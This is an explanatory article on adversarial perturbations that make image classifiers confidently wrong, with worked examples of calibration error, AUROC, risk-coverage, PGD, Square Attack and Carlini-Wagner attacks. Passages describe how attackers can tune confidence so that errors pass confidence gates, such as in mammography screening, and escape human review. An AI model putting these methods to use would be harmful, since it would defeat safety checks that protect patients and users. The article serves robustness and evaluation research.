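# Adversarial attacks that raise a model's confidence in wrong answers, and how calibration error measures them

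## Classifier confidence, calibration and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or mammograms into "normal" or "suspicious". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Along with the class, they output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the answer is right. Many systems accept answers with high confidence and reject the rest or pass them to a person. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input to alter the classifier's output, and some of these attacks produce wrong answers with high confidence. Researchers measure part of the damage as calibration error, the gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.

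### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers and need not sum to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there are two classes, cat with a logit of 4 and dog with a logit of 0, then e^4 is about 54.6 and e^0 is 1, so cat gets 54.6/55.6, or 98.2%, and dog gets 1.8%. The classifier answers "cat" with 98.2% confidence.

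Confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits (104 and 100 would also give 98.2%), and it rises quickly as the gap widens. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. An attacker who widens the gap from 1 to 4 therefore raises the confidence from 73.1% to 98.2% without changing the answer. Softmax probabilities must also add up to 1, so a classifier that only has the classes cat and dog still divides the probability between them when shown a photograph of a teapot, and it may give one of them a high probability. The softmax formula does not ensure that answers given with 98.2% confidence are right 98.2% of the time.

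### What calibration promises

That tie is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a simple case: if a classifier gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. In symbols,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Large networks are often poorly calibrated even without an attack. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that a large network soon classifies almost all its training examples correctly, and that training can then still reduce the loss (the penalty for giving the right class too little probability)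 by raising the network's confidence. They don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

The probability in the definition is taken over a whole distribution of inputs and labels, which is the most important thing about it when there is an attacker. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the classical notion covers the entire population that the algorithm scores, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single image. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. *On Individual Risk* (2014) accordingly treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check, one that a forecaster can pass while still doing a good deal wrong.

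A stricter form of calibration requires confidence to be correct for each input separately. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, when no exact input is likely to appear twice, no test on a finite dataset can verify this property for a forecaster that always returns the same output for the same input, as ordinary classifiers do.

An attacker can make a well-calibrated classifier miscalibrated just by choosing which inputs it receives. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If an attacker learns which 100 it got wrong and submits only those, unaltered, the classifier will be 90% confident and wrong every time. The earlier measurement was accurate, but it applied to the original mix of inputs. Perturbing images makes the attack easier because the attacker can create inputs that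 the classifier gets wrong instead of searching for them.

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With logits of 4 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 98.2% to 88.1% without changing the predicted class. Engineers choose the T that minimises the loss on a held-out set of labelled examples. On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 16.5% to 1.3%. They state that the method assumes the held-out examples and later test inputs come from the same distribution. Adversarial inputs violate this assumption because the held-out examples are unattacked. With two classes, a wider gap between the logits means higher confidence at any temperature, so an attack that widens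 the gap still raises the confidence after rescaling.

### The confidence gate

A system can use confidence as a safety measure by setting a threshold. A confidence gate accepts answers above the threshold and rejects those below it or refers them to a person. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated such a gate on past examinations. An AI system classified each mammogram as normal or suspicious, and two thresholds determined whether the classification counted as confident. The radiologist read the suspicious scans and every scan on which the system was unsure. AI systems are also used in live screening, though not necessarily with this arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* draws on 12 German sites that used an AI system between July 2021 and February 2023.

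In the simulated arrangement, the main danger is that the model labels a scan showing cancer "normal" with high confidence. If its confidence were low, the scan would go to the radiologist, who might catch the error.

A gate can be very effective on unattacked inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of an image classifier that is right about 95% of the time. If its user keeps only the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy on those rises to about 99.5%. They also point out that the scores need not be probabilities. A gate can work well even with a badly calibrated classifier, as long as wrong answers score lower than right ones.

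People also use a model's confidence, though more loosely, to decide whether to rely on its answers. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites user studies in which people relied more heavily on an AI system when it showed high confidence, and in which a few confident mistakes were enough to damage both their trust and their performance.

### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same altered image could also mislead a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a similar definition, a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change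 to a real one, with the aim of producing a wrong output. Some attacks aim only to change the confidence, so "adversarial perturbation" here means any small change made to an input to alter the model's output.

The perturbation budget sets a numerical limit on how much an attacker can change an image. It is most commonly measured with the L-infinity norm, which caps the change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives this as the budget on a public leaderboard for attacks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The main alternative, the L2 norm, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the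 others hardly change.

A change of 3% per pixel can be enough to alter a classifier's answer because many small effects add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In a linear model, each pixel value contributes to the score in proportion to its weight. If the attacker changes every value by the full budget, choosing each direction so that all the effects push the score the same way, the score shifts by the budget times the number of values times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose the weights that set the gap between the cat and dog scores average 0.05 in size. A budget of 8/255 can then move the gap by about 4.8. That turns a gap of 4 in favour of cat into a gap of 0.8 in favour of dog or, in the other direction, widens it to 8.8, which gives a confidence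 above 99.9%. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their attacks on several networks supported this.

A perturbation budget is a convention for comparing experiments. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L-infinity norm as a stand-in for whether images look the same to a person, and called for better measures. A real attacker has no reason to stop at 8 steps if no person will see the image.

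### Access, and two ways of searching

An attacker's options also depend on how much of the model he can see. A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and its gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, or build attacks on a substitute model and hope they transfer, as the images of Szegedy and colleagues did. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, from full (white-box) to minimal (black-box), with grey-box attacks in between. It regards white-box attacks as tests against the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical. Its broad definition of white-box includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence.

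The standard white-box procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues write each step as

new image = project(current image + step size × sign of the gradient of the loss).

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker then pulls any value outside the budget back to the limit, which is called projection, and repeats the process from the new point. If the budget is 8, each step is 2, and a pixel starts at its original value of 100, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so projection returns it to 108.

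The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single large step, while PGD is much more effective because it corrects its direction along the way. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

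*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs no gradients. It first lays thin vertical stripes over the image, each at the upper or lower limit of the allowed perturbation. The program then picks a square patch at a random position, pushes the colours inside it to one limit or the other, and sends the result to the classifier. It keeps the patch if the right class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops when the label changes or the queries run out. The method is crude, but it sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, partly because some defences only scramble the gradients. The search needs the classifier's confidence scores, so an attacker must use other methods against a service that publishes only the label.

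Neither procedure has to be used to make the model wrong. Obadinma and colleagues used both to build attacks that change the model's confidence and reject any perturbation that alters the label.

### Two routes to a confident wrong answer

A label-changing attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a slight perturbation, "gibbon" with 99.3%. Other attacks are label-preserving and change only the network's confidence in its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv perturbed two pictures, one of a real tank and one of binoculars that a network had mislabelled "tank" with low confidence. Afterwards, the network was more confident about the binoculars than about the tank.

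Put a gate at 90% in front of the first network. It refuses the panda, which was right, and accepts the gibbon.

A label-preserving attack can produce a confident wrong answer only where the classifier was already wrong. If the classifier has a 5% error rate, the attacker can use only that 5% of ordinary inputs, plus any other errors he can find. Accuracy does not change, so anyone who monitors only accuracy will miss the attack. A label-changing attack can start from any right answer, but it must change the logits more, first closing the gap between them and then opening it in favor of the wrong class. If it stops as soon as the label flips, as Square Attack does in its published form, the wrong answer may have little more than 50% confidence with two classes, and a confidence gate would reject it. PGD has no such stopping rule and usually continues well past that point. In the binoculars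 example, the wrong class already had the higher logit, so the attacker only had to widen the gap.

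## How expected calibration error and confidence changes register an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect on a classifier's confidence by comparing the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same test images before and after the attack. This comparison can mislead because ECE can rise steeply when no confidence has changed, and it can stay at zero when the confidences no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones. Other measures, especially the change in confidence on each input, help distinguish these cases.

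### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and ignore its sign. ECE is the average of these differences, in which each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers it holds. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, slightly simplified,

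ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the accuracy in that bin and conf_m its average confidence.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at a confidence of 0.90 and gets 54 right, and it gives the other 40 at 0.65 and gets 26 right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups (54/60 = 0.90 and 26/40 = 0.65), so ECE is zero. Over all 100 answers, accuracy and mean confidence are both 80%.

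An attacker now raises the confidence of the 20 wrong answers to 0.95 and leaves the 80 right answers alone. No label changes, so accuracy stays at 80%. Take ten equal bins and count 0.90 in the top one. The top bin now holds 74 answers, 54 right ones at 0.90 and 20 wrong ones at 0.95, with an average confidence of 0.914 and an accuracy of 0.730. The bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds only the 26 right answers at 0.65, so its accuracy is 1. This gives

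ECE = 0.74 × 0.184 + 0.26 × 0.35 = 0.227.

The 26 right answers, which the attacker never touched, account for 0.091 of the 0.227. Their confidence is still 0.65, but the 14 wrong answers that used to share their bin have left it, so the classifier now looks underconfident there.

A reliability diagram shows this better than a single number. It plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. In the example, both points lie on the diagonal before the attack, and afterwards one lies below it and one above. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so an error in a bin of three answers can look as serious as one in a bin of three thousand. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) suggest splitting the calibration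 error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total. In the example, with ten bins, these parts are 0.136 and 0.091.

### What accuracy and mean confidence imply about ECE

Many papers report accuracy and mean confidence but no ECE. Those two numbers still set a minimum:

ECE ≥ |accuracy − mean confidence|.

The right-hand side is what ECE would be with a single bin, where overconfident and underconfident answers cancel before the absolute value is taken. Using several bins prevents cancellation between them, so the two sides are equal only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves more generally that putting answers with different confidences into one bin leaves ECE unchanged only when all the differences between confidence and accuracy inside the bin have the same sign.

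In the example, the attack raises mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.845. The minimum is therefore 0.045, about a fifth of the ECE computed with ten bins.

In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) write the same minimum as the difference between two products. The first is the share of wrong answers times the average confidence in them. The second is the share of right answers times the average doubt about them, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Before the attack both products are 0.145, so they cancel and the minimum is zero. The attack raises the first to 0.19 and leaves the second at 0.145.

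ECE also has an upper limit. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. That average is the sum of the same two products, which is 0.335 after the attack. The attacked answers therefore have an ECE between 0.045 and 0.335 for any choice of bins.

### Confidence change

ECE does not show which answers the attacker moved, or in which direction. If a classifier is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.70, an attack that raises every confidence to 0.85 lowers ECE from 0.10 to 0.05, and experiments have found overconfidence attacks that lower it in this way. The confidence change measures the movement itself. For one input,

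confidence change = confidence after the attack − confidence before it,

and researchers average it over a stated group of inputs.

The measured change in confidence depends heavily on which answers are averaged. In the example, average confidence rises by 22.5 points over the 20 wrong answers, from 0.725 to 0.95, and does not change over the 80 right ones, so the average change over all 100 is only 4.5 points. Wrong answers are usually a minority, so an overall average dilutes the change that matters most for safety. If the attacker also lowered confidence in each right answer by about 5.6 points, the average change over all 100 would be zero.

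Confidence before and after an attack must be measured on the same inputs. Suppose an attack works only on the 40 inputs where confidence was 0.65, and raises it to 0.75. Comparing the successful attacks (0.75) with the whole unattacked test set (0.80) would suggest that the attack lowered confidence by 5 points, when it raised confidence by 10 points on every input it affected. This mistake is easy to make with label-changing attacks because they tend to succeed first on inputs where the gap between the top two logits is small, and those inputs start with lower confidence. Decision models that assign a severity class to each case need the same paired comparison.

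Some studies average the absolute change instead. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, do this for six mild alterations of an image, such as blur and a slight rotation. Absolute changes cannot cancel, but they don't show whether confidence rose or fell. Kalita and Singh also warn that their measure compares the highest probability before and after even when the predicted class has changed, so a flip from "cat" at 0.80 to "dog" at 0.80 counts as no change. The signed version has the same limitation. When the panda image was classified as a gibbon, confidence rose, while the probability of "panda" fell below 1%. Both descriptions are correct, so a reader needs to know whether a paper is tracking the highest probability or the probability of the original class.

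### When the attack changes the labels

If an attacker makes all 100 answers in the unattacked example wrong without changing their confidence, sixty wrong answers have a confidence of 0.90 and forty have 0.65. Accuracy is zero in every bin, so the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin equals the bin's confidence. ECE therefore rises from 0, its best possible value, to the mean confidence of 0.80, which is very bad, even though no confidence changed.

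If the attacker then pushes all 100 wrong answers to 0.99, ECE rises to 0.99. The push adds only 0.19.

The arithmetic is general. Whenever confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If that holds before and after the attack, then

calibration shift = rise in mean confidence + fall in accuracy,

where the calibration shift is ECE after the attack minus ECE before it on the same inputs. Successful label-changing attacks often take accuracy most of the way to zero, so the second term is usually much the larger. The ECE reported after such an attack mostly records lost accuracy, which the paper has normally reported already.

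ECE can rank attacks in the wrong order for a system with a confidence gate. Suppose a third attack makes all 100 answers wrong but lowers their confidence to 0.30, which is possible when there are many classes. Its ECE is 0.30, higher than the 0.227 of the attack that changed confidence only on the 20 wrong answers. But a gate at 0.90 rejects every answer under the third attack, while it accepts all 20 wrong answers under the other.

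A researcher can separate the two effects by computing ECE a second time, with the new outcomes and the old confidences. In the example, this gives 0.80, so only the remaining 0.19 is due to the change in confidence. The split is less exact when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because changing confidences also moves answers between bins, but it is still more informative than the total alone.

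### Whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones

A gate needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC of confidence (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance.

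The example has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Before the attack, the right answer has the higher confidence in 756 pairs and ties in 688, so AUROC is (756 + 344)/1,600, or 0.69. After the attacker raises the wrong answers to 0.95, every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one, and AUROC is 0. Mean confidence alone would show a rise of 4.5 points.

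*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that AUROC doesn't change when scores are rescaled but stay in the same order, so it can miss an attack that raises confidence. If an attacker moves every score of 0.65 to 0.97 and every score of 0.90 to 0.99, AUROC stays at 0.69, but ECE rises to 0.18. A gate at 0.90 that used to accept 60 answers with 6 errors now accepts all 100 with 20 errors. AUROC is also undefined when every answer is wrong, so it cannot measure the most successful label-changing attacks.

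Papers on attack detection often use the name AUROC for a different measure. In one experiment, Kalita and Singh report an AUROC of 0.37 for confidence under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. This figure measures how well confidence separates attacked images from unattacked ones. A value below 0.5 suggests that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence, but it does not measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

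The risk-coverage curve shows how an attack affects a gate at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of answers the gate accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Galil and El-Yaniv's image classifier, for example, has a risk of 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage. In the worked example, a gate at 0.90 starts with a coverage of 60% and a risk of 10%. After the attack on the wrong answers, the same gate has a coverage of 74% and a risk of 27%. An operator who responded to these errors by raising the threshold to 0.95 would increase the risk to 100%, because the gate would then accept only the 20 wrong answers.

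ECE cannot show whether a model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% accuracy, a mean confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0. If an attacker sets every confidence to 0.80, ECE and mean confidence stay the same, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and no confidence threshold can separate the two.

### Scores that count each answer

Several measures avoid bins by scoring every answer separately. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fuller version for many classes compares the whole set of probabilities with the true label. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, note that the Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a second term, which is smaller when confidence separates right answers from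 wrong ones well. ECE lacks this second term. Setting every confidence to 0.80 raises the Brier score from 0.145 to 0.160.

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the true class. It rises steeply for near-certain errors. With two classes, a wrong answer has a loss of 3.0 at 0.95 confidence and 6.9 at 0.999, and the loss has no upper limit. Raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.999 on one of n answers can increase ECE by at most 0.049/n.

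Martin-Maroto and colleagues base their criticism of ECE on this difference. ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence, but at 0.55 the gap means an error rate of 50% instead of 45%, while at 0.95 it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as expected. They prove that ECE can stay below 1/n, where n is the number of answers, while a single confident error makes the risk arbitrarily large. Their replacement, the Calibrated Size Ratio, adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by n. A calibrated classifier scores about 1. A score of 4 means that a calibrated classifier would have needed four times as many answers to produce these errors by chance. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because among 100 answers, one mislabelled test image at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 100 to the ratio, and a wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes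 it undefined.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which Obadinma and colleagues report next to ECE, uses the same scale but needs no bins, so the choice of bin edges can't affect it. To compute it, one keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, going from the least to the most confident answer and adding answers with equal confidence in one step. The error is the furthest this total gets from zero, divided by the number of answers. After the attack on the 20 wrong answers, the total climbs to 14.5 over the right answers and then drops to −4.5, so the error is 14.5/100, or 0.145. Overconfidence at one confidence level can still offset underconfidence at another.

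The table shows all of these measures for the worked example. Log loss is for two classes, and ECE uses ten equal-width bins, with a confidence of 0.90 placed in the top bin.

| Measure | Before the attack | 20 wrong answers raised to 0.95 | All answers wrong, old confidence | All answers wrong at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
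| ECE | 0 | 0.227 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.69 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Error rate at a gate of 0.90 | 10% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.655 | 0.980 |
| Log loss | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 4.61 |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 100 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov error | 0 | 0.145 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The last two columns differ only in confidence. Most of the increase in ECE, the Brier score and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error had already occurred when the labels changed. Log loss and the Calibrated Size Ratio respond much more strongly to the final increase in confidence, so they are better for comparing attacks that all make the classifier wrong.

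### How bins and sample size change the result

The ECE of 0.227 depends on an arbitrary choice of which bin 0.90 belongs to. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, which puts 0.90 in the bin that ends there. This separates the 54 right answers at 0.90 from the 20 wrong answers at 0.95, and ECE becomes 0.335, the maximum possible for these answers. With a single bin, ECE is 0.045. The attack is the same in all three cases, and ECE before the attack is 0 in each.

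Real confidences can be nearly as clumped as these invented ones. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and most answers received one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, switching between 10 and 20 bins changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value. An attack that drives many confidences towards the same high value could make an image classifier's ECE similarly sensitive to the number of bins.

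Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that averaging within bins can lower the measured error but never raise it, and they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. The errors cancel because confidence is too low for half the answers in each bin and too high for the other half. They found a smaller effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recalibrated a network with 64.3% accuracy and measured its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 separate images. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. They found the same pattern for ECE.

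Small samples, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. A perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.8 will seldom get exactly 8 of 10 answers right, and because ECE uses absolute differences, surpluses and shortfalls both increase it. If such a classifier's answers are spread equally across ten bins, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives the general result that the expected estimate lies above the true value and falls as the sample grows. Attacks are slow to run, so a researcher may attack only a few hundred images and compare their ECE with that of the full test set. Some of the difference would then come from the sample size.

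Using more bins reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Kumar and colleagues show that each bin adds a bias of about 1/n to the squared calibration error, where n is the number of answers. An older correction from weather forecasting subtracts an estimate of that bias. They prove that with this correction, the number of answers needed to estimate the error grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins.

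To measure these errors in practice, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and generated new labels from known probabilities, so that they knew the true calibration error. Binned ECE belongs to a family of methods that fit a calibration curve and score it on the same answers, and most of these methods overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials. Berta and colleagues' own method learns a correction on some of the answers and measures how much it helps on the rest, so on average it cannot overestimate the error. But ECE with 15 bins holding equal numbers of answers did about as well as their default method on the ordinary two-class error. Calibration error is hardest to estimate when a classifier is close to calibrated, as many of these were, with a median true error of 0.012. A shift of 0.01 under attack may well be an artefact of sampling, but a shift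 of 0.2 is unlikely to be.

No estimator of ECE is reliable for every possible classifier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem to this effect for the squared version of ECE. If a classifier's probabilities can take every value in some interval around 0.5, any estimator has a worst-case average error of at least 0.125, however large the sample. Binned ECE is easier to estimate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an upper limit that needs no assumptions about the shape of the data. If the bins are fixed in advance, then with 95% certainty the true binned ECE is at most the measured value plus √(2 ln 20 / n), where n is the number of answers. This margin is 0.24 for 100 answers and 0.024 for 10,000.

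Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a measure that does not use bins. It sorts the answers by predicted probability, multiplies each answer's error (outcome minus probability) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Neighbours have almost the same probability, so if the classifier is calibrated, their errors are unrelated and the products average to about zero. The measure is close to the true squared calibration error as long as the calibration gap does not swing up and down too often as the probability rises. This is a mild assumption for an ordinary classifier, but it is less safe when an attacker chooses the confidences.

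It is reasonable to expect these biases to cancel in a comparison of two ECE values when the two sets of confidences have similar distributions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) argues that they cancel in its own comparisons. An attack changes the distribution, so the biases may not cancel. In the worked example, the choice of bins makes no difference to ECE before the attack but a large difference after it, so the calibration shift varies from 0.045 to 0.335 depending on the bins.

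### What a report of an attack should contain

A reader can reconstruct most of what happened from the following numbers, all computed on the same inputs before and after the attack:

- Accuracy, mean confidence and ECE, with the number of inputs, the number of bins and the rule for values on a bin edge. Resampling the inputs gives an interval for ECE; Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 resamples.
- The average confidence change, input by input, for answers that were right both times, wrong both times, and right before but wrong after, with the size of each group. The averages should include inputs on which the attack failed, or state that they leave them out.
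- The AUROC of confidence for right against wrong answers, wherever both kinds exist.
- The share of answers a gate accepts and the error rate among them, at the threshold the system uses. If there is no fixed threshold, the whole risk-coverage curve serves instead.
- Log loss or the Brier score, as a check that does not depend on bins.
- For a label-changing attack, the ECE that results from the new outcomes and the old confidences, and the mean confidence of the answers that the attack turned wrong.

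## Ordinary misclassification attacks on image classifiers

Most attacks on image classifiers are designed only to produce a wrong answer, but the answer is usually also confident because the standard procedure keeps altering the image in the same direction after the label has changed. Whether a check that rejects low-confidence answers catches the error depends on how far the attacker alters the image.

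### Why maximising the loss produces confident errors

PGD raises the classifier's loss on the right label. With two classes, that loss depends only on the margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The loss is 0.02 at a margin of 4, 0.69 at 0, and 4.02 at −4, and it keeps rising as the margin falls further. Below zero, a lower margin means higher confidence in the wrong class, so an attacker who maximises the loss also maximises the confidence of the error, limited only by the perturbation budget.

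A first-order approximation, which applies the earlier calculation for linear models to the margin, shows how far a given budget takes him. Write g_i for the rate at which the margin changes with pixel value i. Moving each value by the full budget ε against the sign of g_i lowers the margin by ε|g_i| per value, so

new margin ≈ old margin − ε × ‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of the absolute values of all the g_i.

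Suppose the margin is 4 and the L1 norm is 400, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR image, that norm is an average rate of 0.13 per value.

| Budget | Fall in margin | New margin | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | right | 98.2% |
| 2/255 | 3.14 | 0.86 | right | 70% |
| 4/255 | 6.27 | −2.27 | wrong | 91% |
| 8/255 | 12.55 | −8.55 | wrong | 99.98% |

The label changes at a budget of 2.55/255. At twice that budget, the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it originally was in the right one. A gate that requires 90% confidence rejects the image at budgets between about 1.15/255 and 3.95/255, because neither answer reaches the threshold. Above that range it accepts the wrong answer, so in this example it stops only attackers whose budget is barely large enough to change the label.

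Because the rates g_i change with the image, PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, and the formula becomes less accurate as the budget grows. Kalita and Singh prove an exact bound for the logits. An alteration can change the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the resulting shift in the logits. Overturning a margin of 4 therefore takes a shift of at least 2.83, as when the right class's logit falls by 2 and its rival's rises by 2. By the same reasoning, reaching a margin of −4 takes a shift of at least 5.66. The bound holds for any network, but it doesn't give the size of the pixel change needed to produce such a shift.

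With more than two classes, a high loss does not strictly require a confident error. The loss depends only on the probability of the right class, so the attacker could in principle leave nine wrong classes at 11% each. The gradient makes this unlikely, because the loss rises with each wrong class's logit at a rate equal to that class's current probability. If one wrong class has 30% and another has 3%, raising the first logit increases the loss ten times as fast, so the lead of the class already ahead tends to grow.

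### Attacks that stop early or choose their confidence

Some attacks, such as Square Attack and DeepFool, stop once the label changes. DeepFool, a white-box method from 2016, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, where two classes tie, and ends just beyond it. A 95% success rate for such an attack is weak evidence of how well it would work against a system that rejects low-confidence predictions, because that system would usually reject these errors.

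Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the size of the push a setting. Their attacker picks a target class and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. The second term falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes. Once the target leads by κ, the second term stops falling, and the attacker can reduce the total only by making the perturbation smaller. If κ is 0, the search ends at the decision boundary. If κ is 4, the network's confidence in the wrong answer is about 98% with two classes and at least 86% with ten. Carlini and Wagner used larger values of κ to make attacks that also mislead other networks.

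In the example above, a lead of 4 for the wrong class requires a budget of 5.1/255. The attacker can also set κ so that the model's wrong answers have the same confidence as its typical right answers, which keeps their confidence from looking suspicious.

### Early measurements

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that their one-step attack caused confident errors on images of handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64/255, which is very large by later standards. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its errors. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the deeper kind of network on both ordinary and attacked digits, its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors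 was still 81.4%.

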